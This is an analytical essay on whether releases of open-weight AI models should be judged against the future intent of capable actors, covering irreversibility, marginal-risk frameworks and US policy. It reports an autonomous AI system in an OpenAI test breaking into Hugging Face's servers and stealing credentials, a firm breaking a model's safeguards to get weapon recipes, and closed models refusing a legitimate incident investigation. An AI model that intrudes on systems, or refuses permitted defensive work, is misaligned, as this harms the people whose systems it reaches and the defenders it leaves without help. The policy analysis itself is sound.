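# Changing adversary intent and the permanence of released AI model weights

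## What a weight release fixes and what can still change

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. A developer cannot take back such a release, which is one reason governments, companies and researchers disagree about which models are safe to publish. Much of the disagreement concerns what a model can do and how easily somebody could misuse it. A less familiar concern is that the states and groups best placed to do damage with a model may not want to when it is released. War, radicalisation or a change of regime may change their minds later, when they already have copies.

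### Weights and access

A model's parameters, or weights, are numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set these numbers by training the model on many examples, according to a July 2024 report on widely available weights by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed. Anyone who obtains the finished weights avoids that cost. Adapting them to a new purpose typically takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and whoever adapts them can pass the result on.

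"Open source" is a common but loose label for these models, because most developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, and some attach licences that limit use. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treats the availability of the weights as the key variable that makes a model open. That is the right test for questions of misuse, since the weights are what a user needs to run and alter the model.

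Under closed access, people can use a model only through its developer's service, and the developer can monitor, restrict or end that use. Customers send requests through an app or a programming interface and never receive the weights. In examples from Bengio and colleagues, other companies' software could still send requests to Anthropic's Claude 4, and OpenAI's customers could still fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on their own examples.

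### What the developer can still do

A developer that keeps its model closed can still act if it learns, months after launch, that the model gives real help with something dangerous. It can fix the model for everybody at once. It can filter inputs and outputs, and because it controls every point of access, it can enforce a usage policy, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* explains. It can also watch for suspicious requests, close an account or shut the model down.

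Developers that keep their weights private have imperfect control over their models. NTIA notes that users also bypass the safeguards of closed models, for instance by "jailbreaking" them with cleverly worded requests. Thieves might steal the weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. But a developer that still controls access can act on abuse it initially missed.

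After an open-weight release, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anybody install it, so a user who wants the flaw can keep the old file. The developer also has no account to close if someone misuses the model, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) describes models that people run on their own hardware as hard or impossible to monitor. A licence can forbid certain uses, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that this may achieve little, citing the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards that the developer built into the model. Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies in joint guidance that once organisations hold the weights, safeguards that the provider runs are "no longer universally enforceable",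 according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026).

Most of a developer's influence over an open-weight model therefore comes before publication. The technical staff of the UK AI Security Institute rate two measures among the most important: keeping dangerous material out of the training data, and giving auditors full access to the model to measure the worst it could do after modification. They say that both reduce risk but that no current method offers a hard guarantee. Developers can also release a model in stages, to larger and larger groups, and watch what happens at each stage. They can still recall the model until the last stage, when the weights go to everyone.

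### What "irreversible" means

Releasing a model's weights is permanent in a narrow sense. Bengio and colleagues write that once the public can download the weights, nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can still take a model down, which makes copies harder to find and puts a significant barrier in front of many casual malicious users. GitHub made a related point in a comment that NTIA quotes, saying that even publicly posted material is obscure by default and that wide availability depends on platforms that help people discover it.

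After a developer takes a model down, a motivated actor can still get it if anyone has stored the file or posted it elsewhere. Some developers give up even the partial control that a hosting site offers. Mistral AI, for example, released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed, as NTIA observes, to keep any one party from controlling distribution. Developers also cannot see what people do with downloaded copies, so they cannot confirm that every copy has been deleted.

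Released copies of a model's weights are permanent, but running them takes hardware. Solaiman and colleagues estimated in early 2025 that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end NVIDIA processors, or about $200,000 of hardware before the cost of servers. Smaller models that imitate a large one are much cheaper to run, and they found that one such version of DeepSeek's R1 would work on a personal computer. The need for hardware leaves governments some leverage. NTIA notes that large models are more likely to depend on commercial data centres, which affects how well legal measures such as takedown requests can work. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still have an effect at the right chokepoints even though the developer has lost control. Still, a $200,000 cost that keeps out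 a hobbyist is minor for a state, so the remaining obstacles least constrain the actors whose change of intent would be most dangerous.

The UK AI Security Institute also mentions the remedy of replacing a withdrawn model with a safer version, so that the old one falls out of use sooner. This should work on users who just want the better product, but someone who prefers the old model because it is dangerous has no reason to switch, at least until other tools overtake it.

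A developer that keeps its weights closed this year can publish them next year, but in CSET's words, "Once opened, a model cannot later be closed or effectively contained." Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known its option value. Bengio and colleagues discuss irreversibility in terms of flaws that nobody can patch everywhere and users who already want to do harm. They draw no conclusion about users whose motives change, and the argument must be extended before anyone can draw one.

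### Capability, intent and added risk

Capability is what an actor could do with its skills, money, equipment and models. Intent is whether the actor wants to cause a given harm and would try to. Bengio and colleagues rely on this distinction when they observe that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. Skill is part of capability, but incentive is part of intent, so users who lack an incentive could gain one without learning anything new.

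A capability tier groups attackers by skill and resources, regardless of what they want, so a friendly state and an enemy state with equal laboratories belong to the same tier. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of people who might steal weights, from amateur hackers to nation-states. Developers use similar tiers when they promise to protect their own weights against, say, cybercrime syndicates.

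Uplift is the ability a model gives an actor beyond what the actor could get without it. It depends on the actor, because a model that would teach a novice a great deal may add little for a team of specialists. One of NTIA's concerns about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is that open weights reach actors who could not have developed advanced models themselves. Uplift also depends on timing. If the actor would have got the same ability from another source two years later, those two years are the uplift window.

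Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to the risk from tools already available. NTIA's strict version counts a risk as marginal only if open weights raise it above the level posed by closed models, by other technologies such as internet search engines, and by open weights already in circulation. The purpose is to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives that are just as dangerous. NTIA adds that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another.

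The measure has two weaknesses that bear on permanence. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk add up even when each looks acceptable alone. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5 per cent over the previous level, it would end up 63 per cent above the starting point. The evidence also tends to come late, because researchers mostly study models that are already out. NTIA therefore concedes that proof of a risk serious enough to justify restricting weights might arise only after their release.

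NTIA's conditions compare one technology with another, but they don't specify whose aims the analyst should assume, or at what date. Any estimate of risk includes such an assumption, because even a powerful tool adds little danger if nobody who can use it wants to misuse it.

### When only the intent changes

Capability and intent vary separately, so a grid of four cells can hold every actor.

| | Not hostile | Hostile |
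|---|---|---|
| High capability | Could cause serious harm and does not seek to | Could cause serious harm and would act |
| Low capability | Lacks both the means and the wish | Wants to cause harm and lacks the means |

Suppose a state has good engineers, a large computing budget and a copy of an open-weight model, and is at peace with its neighbours. It belongs in the top left cell. If a new government comes to power and prepares for war, the state moves to the top right, with the same engineers, budget and model file. Under closed access, the developer could have cut off the service when the government changed, if it noticed and was willing. Once the developer has published the weights, it can do nothing about the state's copy.

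A release provides uplift, which moves an actor up the grid. Changes in intent move an actor left or right, for reasons the developer does not control, and enemies can also make peace. Public discussion of misuse tends to focus on the actor at the bottom right, who already wants to do harm and gets the means from a new model. But an actor with neither the means nor the wish to do harm can gain the means from a release, do nothing with them for years, and then become hostile. An assessor who considered only the actors that were hostile on the release date would have missed this actor.

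The left-hand column covers a wider range of actors than its heading suggests. Under the definition above, an actor has intent only if it would act, so a bitter enemy deterred by fear of retaliation counts as not hostile, as does a close ally. The ally is more likely to stay in that column.

Military analysts have long multiplied the same two quantities. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces the practice to a 1958 paper on disarmament by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote:

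Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Because perceived threat is the product of capability and intent, it falls to zero if either does. It can also rise steeply while one stays constant. With invented numbers, an actor whose capability is 0.8 and whose intent is 0.05 scores 0.04. If intent rises to 0.5, the score rises tenfold to 0.4, with no new equipment. Threat can fall the same way. Greenhough writes that the threat of the Cold War ended when the fall of the Soviet Union removed the intent but not the capability. This simplifies a complicated event, but it shows how much can depend on intent.

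Singer hoped to reduce capability, and proposed that states hand their weapons over to the United Nations. That works only if somebody can collect and guard the weapons, and nobody can collect every copy of a published model. Governments can still limit hardware or build defences, but neither they nor the developer can take back what the model itself adds to capability.

The formula multiplies an observer's estimates of capability and intent, so it measures perceived threat and may be badly wrong about the actor. Oren (2025), in *How leaders perceive security dangers*, describes the weighing of capabilities and intentions as the mainstream view of threat perception for decades and finds it incomplete. Psychologists have shown that leaders also draw on prior beliefs, fixed images of an enemy and emotion, and Oren adds that the way a danger feels as it unfolds shapes their judgement too. These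 objections weaken the formula as a description of how officials think, but they don't undermine its distinction between what an actor can do and what it wants. A weight release affects the two very differently.

Anyone assessing a release has to make an assumption about intent. They can use the intent that capable actors appear to have today, or an intent distribution, which assigns a probability to each aim that capable actors might hold over a period. Must a developer or regulator judge a release against what capable actors might come to want while the model can still help them? If so, what is left of the argument that a release is safe because the actors able to misuse it have peaceful intentions now?

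## The case for judging a release against future intent

Few writers argue the whole case that a developer should judge a release by what capable actors might want later. Most of its parts are in print, scattered across work on open models, national security and dangerous technology in general. In its strongest form the argument runs like this:

1. The weights persist. Once a developer publishes them, nobody can retrieve every copy.
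2. Capable actors persist. States and groups with the skill and equipment to do serious harm with the model will still exist years later.
3. Their aims can change. An actor with no wish to do harm on the release date may acquire one.
4. The developer cannot respond. It has no means of cutting off, monitoring or correcting the copy held by an actor that turns hostile.
5. The model still helps. When the actor turns hostile, the model offers something that the actor could not easily get elsewhere.
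6. So the intent that capable actors have on the release date is the wrong thing to measure. What matters is the intent they may have for as long as the model gives them uplift.

The conclusion fails without the fifth premise. If a state turns hostile after better tools have become freely available, the old weights add nothing to what it can do, so their permanence is harmless.

Writers on open models mostly defend the claims about the weights and the developer. The claims about actors and their aims have to come from other sources. None of the writers discussed here draws the conclusion, which is an inference from these claims.

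### Why nobody can undo a release

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) gave an early and thorough account of irreversibility in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Writing when GPT-4 and Llama 2 were new, they were concerned about models likely to appear soon and did not claim that existing models were too risky to publish. They warned that a release has no "undo" function if serious harm follows.

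From this they concluded that a developer planning an open release should assess the risks more thoroughly than it otherwise would, with extra internal testing, a staged release and more red-teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its worst behaviour. They wanted assessors to consider what outsiders could turn the model into by training it further, and to look at the institutions and conditions around it. A change of regime would fit here, but Seger and colleagues do not mention one. They hold that the weights persist and that the developer cannot respond, and they have malicious users in mind throughout.

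Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, compare published weights to a public recipe for biological weapons. Such a recipe is "irreversibly proliferated", and anyone can exploit it indefinitely. They think that publishing the weights of a model able to help with weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to make biological weapons.

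They propose different remedies for superpowers and for what they call rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Superpowers would restrain each other's intent through deterrence, since each would expect its rivals to sabotage any AI project that threatened to dominate them. Rogue actors are less predictable, so governments should limit what these actors can do. One proposed limit is an international agreement not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

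That rule comes close to the conclusion of the numbered argument because it applies whatever the users want, but the reasoning behind it is narrower. Hendrycks and colleagues distrust today's rogue actors and count on deterrence to keep restraining great powers. They also doubt that AI companies can realistically protect their weights from the most capable states, so a public release may give those states little beyond what their spies could get.

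### Amodei's position in July 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, set out his view of open weights in a post on 27 July 2026. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had just come close to the performance of leading US models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies then signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign.

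Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He worries about people using powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may increase that risk because developers struggle to apply guardrails or monitor use, and cannot withdraw them after release.

Amodei disputes the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears, a capable model might let an attacker quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defenders would need several years even in the best case. His comparison is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. He wants rigorous testing before release to settle the matter. Hendrycks and colleagues argue more firmly that cures would lag behind engineered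 pathogens, and they point out that many viruses still have no cure.

If the worry is sound, it strengthens the premise that the developer cannot respond. Watching for signs of hostility would be little use in biology, because defenders who waited until an actor's aims changed would finish their work long after the attack. This is an inference from Amodei's claim, and his post doesn't discuss changes of intent.

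He proposes mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment is whether a model does what its developers and users intend). He rejects a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models because the people who would misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The following month, according to Fortune (2026), he wrote that the right rules could allow open weights while addressing their specific risks.

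Critics suspect a commercial motive. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration adviser David Sacks and others say scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release theirs. This suspicion is a good reason to want independent evidence on biological attack and defence, but it does less to weaken the claim about irreversibility, which CSET and Bengio and colleagues also make.

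One part of Amodei's post makes it harder to cite him in support of the argument about future intent. His greatest fear is that authoritarian governments will build models more powerful than America's, and he says that whether those models have open weights is irrelevant to that fear. A state that can train its own leading model has little need of anyone else's, so the numbered argument applies best to actors that could run and adapt a strong model but could not build one.

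### From named enemies to a range of motives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), makes the best-known argument for considering a whole population of actors. He imagines that physicists had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. He considers it lucky that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. Humanity cannot un-invent a technology that turns out to be easy to use and catastrophic.

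A list of known enemies would be a poor way to estimate the danger from the battery bomb. Bostrom assumes a large population with a wide but recognisably human range of motives, in which some fraction of people would choose even the most reckless or self-defeating act, whether from ideological hatred, a desire for revenge, delusion or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group and that no threat of punishment would stop them.

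Bostrom appeals to the law of large numbers, and a simple formula shows why. If each of N people able to use a weapon has an independent probability p of wanting to, then

P(at least one wants to) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each capable person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of attempting an attack, the chance that at least one will is 0.1 per cent for a thousand capable people, 63 per cent for a million and over 99.99 per cent for ten million. The analyst does not have to identify the attacker. The risk depends on how many people have the capability, and a weight release can raise that number.

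Closed access can hold that number down because the developer can block dangerous users, as the essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out. Bostrom proposes something similar for biology, with a few closely monitored providers selling DNA synthesis as a service so that people don't need their own machines. His paper does not discuss the release of AI models.

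In Bostrom's population, intent varies from person to person, whereas the numbered argument concerns change over time. For a large population the difference may be small. People take up violent ideas and drop them, but if the share of people who hold them stays steady, an assessor who used the right share on the release date would already have counted the danger. Bostrom offers one reason the share might grow, which is that an attack gives people the idea of another.

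Even a large change in the number of people with such motives might not alter the risk much. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from easily used weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows in advance whether it would take one willing user or thousands to devastate civilisation with a new weapon. Halving the number of willing users is a small change compared with that uncertainty, which covers several powers of ten.

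States are different because there are so few of them. If ten states each have a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile, and those chances are independent, there is a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one will. The chances often won't be independent, since one war can draw in several governments. The law of large numbers therefore doesn't guarantee a hostile state, and one government's change of mind can change the total substantially.

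Bostrom writes that where only a handful of states hold a dangerous technology, it could help greatly if even a few of them became more peace-loving, and that rivals who regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do would be much less alarming. A shift towards hostility should matter just as much. He also recommends using times of relative peace to build better ways of settling international disputes, which is sensible advice only if the peace may end. He comes closer than the writers on open models to the premise that aims can change, though he is not discussing weights.

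Dangerous materials can also outlast the government that guarded them. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that unsecured enriched uranium and chemical weapons in Russia posed a global threat after the Soviet Union collapsed, until the US Nunn–Lugar programme helped to contain them. They use the episode to show that rivals can cooperate on security. The Americans could help to lock up physical stockpiles, but a weight release takes away that option because copies of the model could be anywhere.

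A reply on the blog Overcoming Bias, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objects that nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with germs, poisons, hacking or anything else. It also warns that reasoning from extreme cases tends to produce bad policy. Bostrom treats it as an open question whether a civilisation-destroying technology lies ahead. The objection weakens any attempt to apply his reasoning to a particular model without evidence. In the formula, N counts only the people whom the model would enable to cause a catastrophe, far fewer than the number who download it.

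### The inference from change to measurement

Even if all five premises are true of a model, it doesn't follow that an assessor should ignore what capable actors want today, because present intent is evidence about future intent. A bank making a twenty-year loan asks about the borrower's current salary because it helps predict whether she will be able to pay in year fifteen. Similarly, a state that has lived peacefully with its neighbours for decades is less likely to be hostile in the future than one that is now mobilising.

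The premises support the narrower conclusion that an assessor should not assume today's intent will last as long as the model remains useful. The observation that no capable actor is hostile now can inform an estimate but cannot replace it. How well that observation predicts a state's aims several years ahead is disputed.

The premises also apply to many things besides AI models. Chemistry textbooks last for years, their readers' aims can change, and publishers cannot recall the copies they have sold. Someone who thinks governments should restrict certain weights but not textbooks has to argue from how much the weights would help a person cause harm and how bad that harm could be. A rule about future intent therefore needs some measure of uplift and potential damage as well as an assumption about intent.

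### Three versions of the rule

People who accept the argument could still adopt rules of very different severity.

| Version | Assumption about intent | What a regulator would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Every actor able to use the model is hostile | Any release that gives some capable actor serious help in causing grave harm |
| Middle | Each capable actor has some probability of turning hostile while the model still helps | Releases whose expected harm over that period outweighs their benefits |
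| Weak | Actors keep today's aims, with an allowance for change | Borderline releases that would be acceptable if the developer could reverse them |

The expected harm that a release adds is the sum, over all capable actors, of

probability of hostile intent × added chance of success × damage

Suppose ten states could use a model in an attack that would kill a million people, and the model raises each state's chance of success by 2 percentage points. None of the ten is hostile today. The expected number of additional deaths depends on what an assessor assumes about intent. It is zero if the assessor considers only present intent, 200,000 if the assessor assumes all ten are hostile, and 2,000 if each has a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile while the model is still useful.

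A regulator who adopts the strong version does not need intelligence about anyone's plans, and her decisions still hold if a coup changes a government's intentions. But she has to treat a friendly democracy with good laboratories as an attacker. Since almost any capable model would be of some use to a hostile army, she would forbid most releases unless she set the bar for harm very high. Hendrycks and colleagues draw a red line at expert-level virology, which shows how a high bar can keep such a rule workable. Amodei's proposed tests do not require an estimate of intent either, because they measure what a model could do in the wrong hands. He leaves open what the tests would find, so his proposal does not commit him to forbidding any particular release.

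The middle version fits the numbered argument best, because the third premise is only that aims can change. A regulator who follows this version might allow the release of a model that gives a few stable states a modest advantage, but block one that gives millions of people a small chance of starting a pandemic. She could also later approve a model she had refused. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially" but may become safe as society builds better defences.

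The hard part for her is estimating the probability of hostility. If the 1 per cent in the example were 0.1 per cent, the expected toll would fall to 200, and at 10 per cent it would rise to 20,000. A developer eager to publish will be tempted to pick a low figure, and an official who fears blame a high one.

Seger and colleagues come closest to the weak version when they ask for a more thorough assessment because release is irreversible. But with another month of red-teaming, a developer can learn more about what its model can do, but not who will govern a particular state in 2030. To allow for changing intent, the developer has to accept less risk. If it would launch a closed model with an estimated risk of up to 10 on some scale, it might publish weights only up to 7. The lower limit would stop the release of weights for a model that scored 8, but it wouldn't change the decision for one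 that scored 3 or 30.

Part of such a margin could reflect option value, which raises the separate question of whether the benefits of waiting outweigh its drawbacks. The developer still has to decide how large the part that covers future intent should be. A developer that picks 7 over 5 or 9 is guessing how likely capable actors are to turn hostile, and the middle version requires it to state that probability openly.

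## The case for judging the added risk now and watching for change

A regulator who weighs the chance that capable actors will turn hostile needs a probability that nobody can measure directly. The opposing view is that she should instead measure how much a release adds to existing dangers, allow it if the addition is small, and watch for changes so that she can treat later models more strictly. Supporters of open weights rarely discuss future intent, so parts of this case extend their general arguments about risk to that question.

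### The marginal-risk framework

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) worked out the method behind this position in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They adapted threat modelling, a computer security practice in which defenders list who might attack a system and how. An analyst using their method estimates marginal risk for one kind of misuse at a time, in six steps. The table shows how they applied the steps to AI that searches software for flaws.

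| Step | What the analyst establishes | Automated search for software flaws, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | The misuse, how it would work, and the malicious actors and their resources | Lone hackers, small groups or state-sponsored attackers |
| 2. Existing risk | How much of this danger exists without open models | Attackers already have free tools, and one exploitable flaw is enough |
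| 3. Existing defences | How society already protects itself | Layered security, and rewards for outsiders who report flaws |
| 4. Evidence of added risk | What open models add, given steps 2 and 3 | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with open models |
| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new or better defences could absorb the addition | Defenders can use AI to find flaws and spot attacks |
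| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion takes for granted | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk in this case to be low. The same steps gave the opposite result for fake sexual images of real people. Open models let non-experts make such images of a particular person, many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and good defences looked hard to find. The method can therefore count against a release. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. This means only that those six do not establish an added risk by themselves.

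The cyber result is dated. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems using thousands of automated actions. The agents ran on a closed developer's models, so the attack is not direct evidence about open weights, but an analyst repeating the exercise now would have to take it into account.

The analyst considers intent at the first step, when she names the "potential malicious actors". Everyone on her list is already hostile, and her remaining questions are about what they can do and how others can stop them. She does forecast how defences will develop at step 5, and at step 6 she states her assumptions about technical progress and how quickly attackers adopt new tools. She could also state an assumption about who will become an attacker, but Kapoor and colleagues' examples do not include one.

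NTIA comes slightly closer in its discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lists "the incentives for engagement in these activities" among the factors that determine how much of a threat open models pose, but does not consider how those incentives might change.

The framework depends less on peaceful intent than this might suggest. An analyst who estimates what a model adds for a state-sponsored attacker with a good laboratory also learns roughly what it adds for a friendly state with the same laboratory, and that estimate still holds if the friendly state's government changes. She goes wrong if she leaves out a capability tier because nobody in it is hostile today. For example, if the only groups now seeking a biological weapon lack laboratories, she may record a small added risk and overlook several peaceful states that could use everything the model offers.

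### Forecasts that nothing can refute

Nobody can disprove the claim that some capable state might turn hostile within ten years, even if ten years pass and none does. If that possibility alone justified restricting the release of model weights, it would also justify restricting chemistry textbooks. A developer could offer no evidence in reply, because no test of a model shows what a foreign government will want.

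Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024) quotes NTIA as saying that the marginal risks and benefits would be extremely difficult to quantify even with a perfect forecast of model performance. Governments' aims are hardly easier to forecast than model performance.

This is a good objection to a rule that treats every capable actor as an enemy merely because it might become one. It is weaker against a rule that assigns probabilities, because we can check against history whether they are roughly right. If an analyst gives each of 100 states a 1 per cent chance of turning hostile in a given year, she should expect about one case a year, and 30 years without one would discredit her figure. Anyone who expects today's peaceful states to stay peaceful is also making a forecast and should have to defend it against the same historical record.

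### When a release adds nothing

Perhaps the strongest argument for this position is that if a model adds nothing to what attackers can already get, the expected harm from releasing it is zero, however hostile they become. A developer who can show this doesn't need to predict anyone's intentions.

Kapoor and colleagues use biology to illustrate added risk. Open language models could give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so could the internet, and two studies from early 2024 found that the models did not significantly improve access to the information an attacker would need. The models tested are now old, but newer ones should still be compared with the internet, and alarming demonstrations often omit that comparison. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the security company Mindgard took a week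 to break the safeguards of Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The model then produced bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents, according to Mindgard. To estimate the added risk, an analyst would also need to know whether the instructions work and whether an attacker could have found them elsewhere.

The added risk of an open model depends on what counts as already available, and both NTIA and Kapoor and colleagues include closed models. Suppose a peaceful state has an ordinary account with a closed service, and someone releases an equally capable open model. Either model would raise the state's chance of success in an attack by 2 percentage points, so on the release date the open model adds nothing. If the state later prepares for war and the closed developer ends its account, the open model adds the full 2 points.

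The true figure is probably somewhere in between, because a determined state could reach the closed service through a front company. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this by telling analysts to examine how well a closed model's safeguards work instead of assuming that closed release is safer. For an actor whose aims may change, analysts should compare the release with what the actor would still have after turning hostile, such as textbooks, its own models and open weights already in circulation.

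### What defenders gain

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face reported that an autonomous AI system broke into its servers through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread between groups of machines over a weekend. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the intrusion came from a test of its own models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's investigation in unusual detail.

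Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. CBS News names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on its own machines. With AI, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

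Hugging Face advises other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run before an incident. It adds that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A developer of closed models could reduce the problem by giving trusted investigators a less restricted version, though they would still have to send the developer their sensitive data. The episode is good evidence that defenders benefit from having some capable open model. It is weaker evidence that they need the most capable one, since GLM-5.2 was good enough.

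If defenders have the same model for years before a state turns hostile, they can use it to find and repair many of the flaws the state would have exploited. The release then helps that state less than it would have on the day the model came out. NTIA makes the related point that a model able to attack systems can also help secure them, but it adds that many developers do their most effective defensive research internally.

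All this assumes that defenders can and do make repairs. A hospital that never updates its software gains nothing from a better tool for finding flaws. In biology, where Amodei expects defence to take years, a peaceful interval helps only if governments use it to stockpile treatments and build the capacity to make vaccines.

### American policy as a test

Supporters of this position expect governments to respond if the danger grows. The United States has tried something close to this approach since 2024, when NTIA published its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report*, which President Biden's executive order on AI had requested. The report's options were to restrict weights, to keep evaluating them while building the capacity to respond, or to accept or promote openness.

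NTIA recommended continued evaluation without restrictions "at this time". It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence through research and audits, set thresholds for concern, and then act if necessary, keeping the option of restricting access to "certain future classes of model weights".

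It also recommended measuring how long open models take to match the leading closed ones. This is the most useful part of the plan for anyone worried about permanence, because a dangerous ability may appear first in a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw. If officials test that model, they can learn what open models will soon be able to do and decide how to respond before anyone publishes open weights with the same ability. A shorter lag gives them less warning, and Kimi K3's near-parity with the leading American models suggests the lag had become short by July 2026.

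The Trump administration moved towards promoting openness in its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), which has a section headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". Semafor reported in *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) that the plan credits American open models with "geostrategic value". The plan also directs a government centre to evaluate leading Chinese models. That passage calls for testing them for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points, which would give officials little information about the models' use in weapons.

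The July 2026 industry letter that Anthropic declined to sign is on Microsoft's website as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Reported numbers of signatories differ because the list grew quickly. Fortune (2026) counted 25 companies at the launch on 24 July, Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's page gives more than 270 companies and organisations as of 3 August.

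The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release, but argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches that outsiders cannot detect. They ask for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions", but say nothing about actors whose aims change. Their standard of proof suits frequent harms such as fraud, where early cases can guide policy, but not an engineered pandemic, where the first case would already be a disaster.

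Within days the White House took a similar line. On 4 August it briefed companies on a voluntary framework for testing advanced models before release, which a June executive order had called for. It has not published the framework, so accounts of it come from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies only to closed models and states that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reported that Chinese open models are exempt too. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said publicly that any regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

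The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told the industry they were considering an extension to open models. Other signs have been mixed. The White House's August list of 15 critical technologies omits open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*). In November a White House official described the administration's policy as "strong support" for open weights (The Straits Times, *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*). But the administration was also considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican committee chairs in the House wanted to bar government agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models.

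So the government has been more faithful to NTIA's advice against restricting open models than to its advice to monitor them. Its new testing programme leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The proposals on Chinese models would burden legitimate American users, the same flaw Amodei saw in a ban. Tests of closed models could still give warning about later open ones, but outsiders cannot check whether officials use them that way.

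Some supporters of openness would accept more testing. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving leading developers antitrust protection when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restrictions the greater danger and expects them to harm innovation and liberty.

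### Watching without recall

The main objection to monitoring is that officials can use what they learn only for later decisions. If they discover, two years after a release, that a state with copies of the model is preparing for war, they can strengthen defences and block the release of a newer model, but the state keeps the old one.

Officials would also see less of the activity they are supposed to monitor. Anthropic runs Claude as a service, which helped it discover that people had used the model in ways that could support biological weapons development, and it banned their accounts. Officials monitoring open-weight models have to rely on tests of the models and ordinary intelligence about the people who hold them.

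Supporters can answer that the next decision matters most, because newer models supersede older ones. An attacker in five years will want the best model available then, and today's model may add almost nothing to it. A government that learns from its mistakes and decides correctly about the newer model has dealt with most of the danger.

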